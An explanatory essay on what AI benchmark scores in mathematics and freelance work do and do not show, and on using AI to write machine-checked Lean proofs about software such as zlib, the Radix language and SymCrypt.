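The difference between two percentage scores doesn't measure how much better a model is at mathematics than at other work, because the mathematics score depends on which problems are chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, but a pre-release version solved only 3 per cent of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures. The 98 per cent score therefore doesn't show that the model is almost five times as good at mathematics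 as at freelance work.

| Test | Who or what decides | Score from guessing | Best reported score | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answer key | Almost 0% | 98% | No single figure |
| TASTE (August 2026) | One researcher's preference | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| Remote Labor Index | Human judges | About 0% | 41.3% | Above 50%, if judges are unbiased |
| TasteVal | Score from experiments | Not comparable | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency | 1 |

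A better test of transfer would be to train copies of one model on mathematics alone and track their scores on freelance projects and research judgement as they got better at mathematics. No developer has published such an experiment with a 2026-generation model.

### Verified software

The easiest place to extend machine-checked mathematics is probably software, because a claim about what a program does can be a theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk given in March, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib to Lean. zlib is a widely used library, written in the language C, that compresses data and restores it. The Lean version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved a theorem about it. For any data d smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and any compression level ℓ,

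decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

The theorem guarantees that the program never corrupts a file below the size limit by compressing and restoring it. Tests can only try some of those files.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything. If both functions returned their input unchanged, decompressing would always recover the original, so the equation would hold even though the program saved no space. The equation also permits a private format that other programs can't read, or a method that takes a year. It applies only to data that the program itself compressed, so it doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file from somebody else. The tests can catch some of these failures, which the proof doesn't rule out.

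Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input wouldn't solve this, because no program could meet that requirement. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least two inputs would have to share an output, and the program couldn't restore both. People want typical files to get much smaller, and somebody has to define "typical" and "much smaller" before a kernel can check a proof that a program does this.

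A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do, and sometimes a simple program can serve as one. De Moura wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree, a branching data structure. He asked an AI for a version that handles large trees better and a proof that it always gives the same result as his. The AI produced about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. De Moura had to check only his own three lines, but any mistake in them would also have been in the new version, because the proof shows only that the two versions give the same result.

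The same approach works for larger programs. In one weekend, ten AI agents built a small programming language called Radix in about 7,400 lines of Lean, none of which de Moura wrote. They proved 52 theorems, including some showing that five methods of simplifying a program don't change its results. The specification for each simplified program is the original program, so nobody has to describe in advance what every Radix program should do.

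A proof about a Lean copy of a program does not directly establish anything about the original C code that other people run. For SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, the aim is to verify the Rust code that engineers write. The proofs then have to be updated whenever the engineers change the code to make it faster.

De Moura expects AI to write the proofs, the code and even drafts of specifications. He thinks people will still have to read each specification and confirm that it says what they meant. In mathematics, experts can often check a definition once and then use it in thousands of theorems. Software projects share fewer definitions, and customers often discover what they want only after trying a version. For example, a client who asks a freelancer for a website that feels trustworthy may recognise a good one on sight but be unable to write that requirement as a statement a kernel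 can check.
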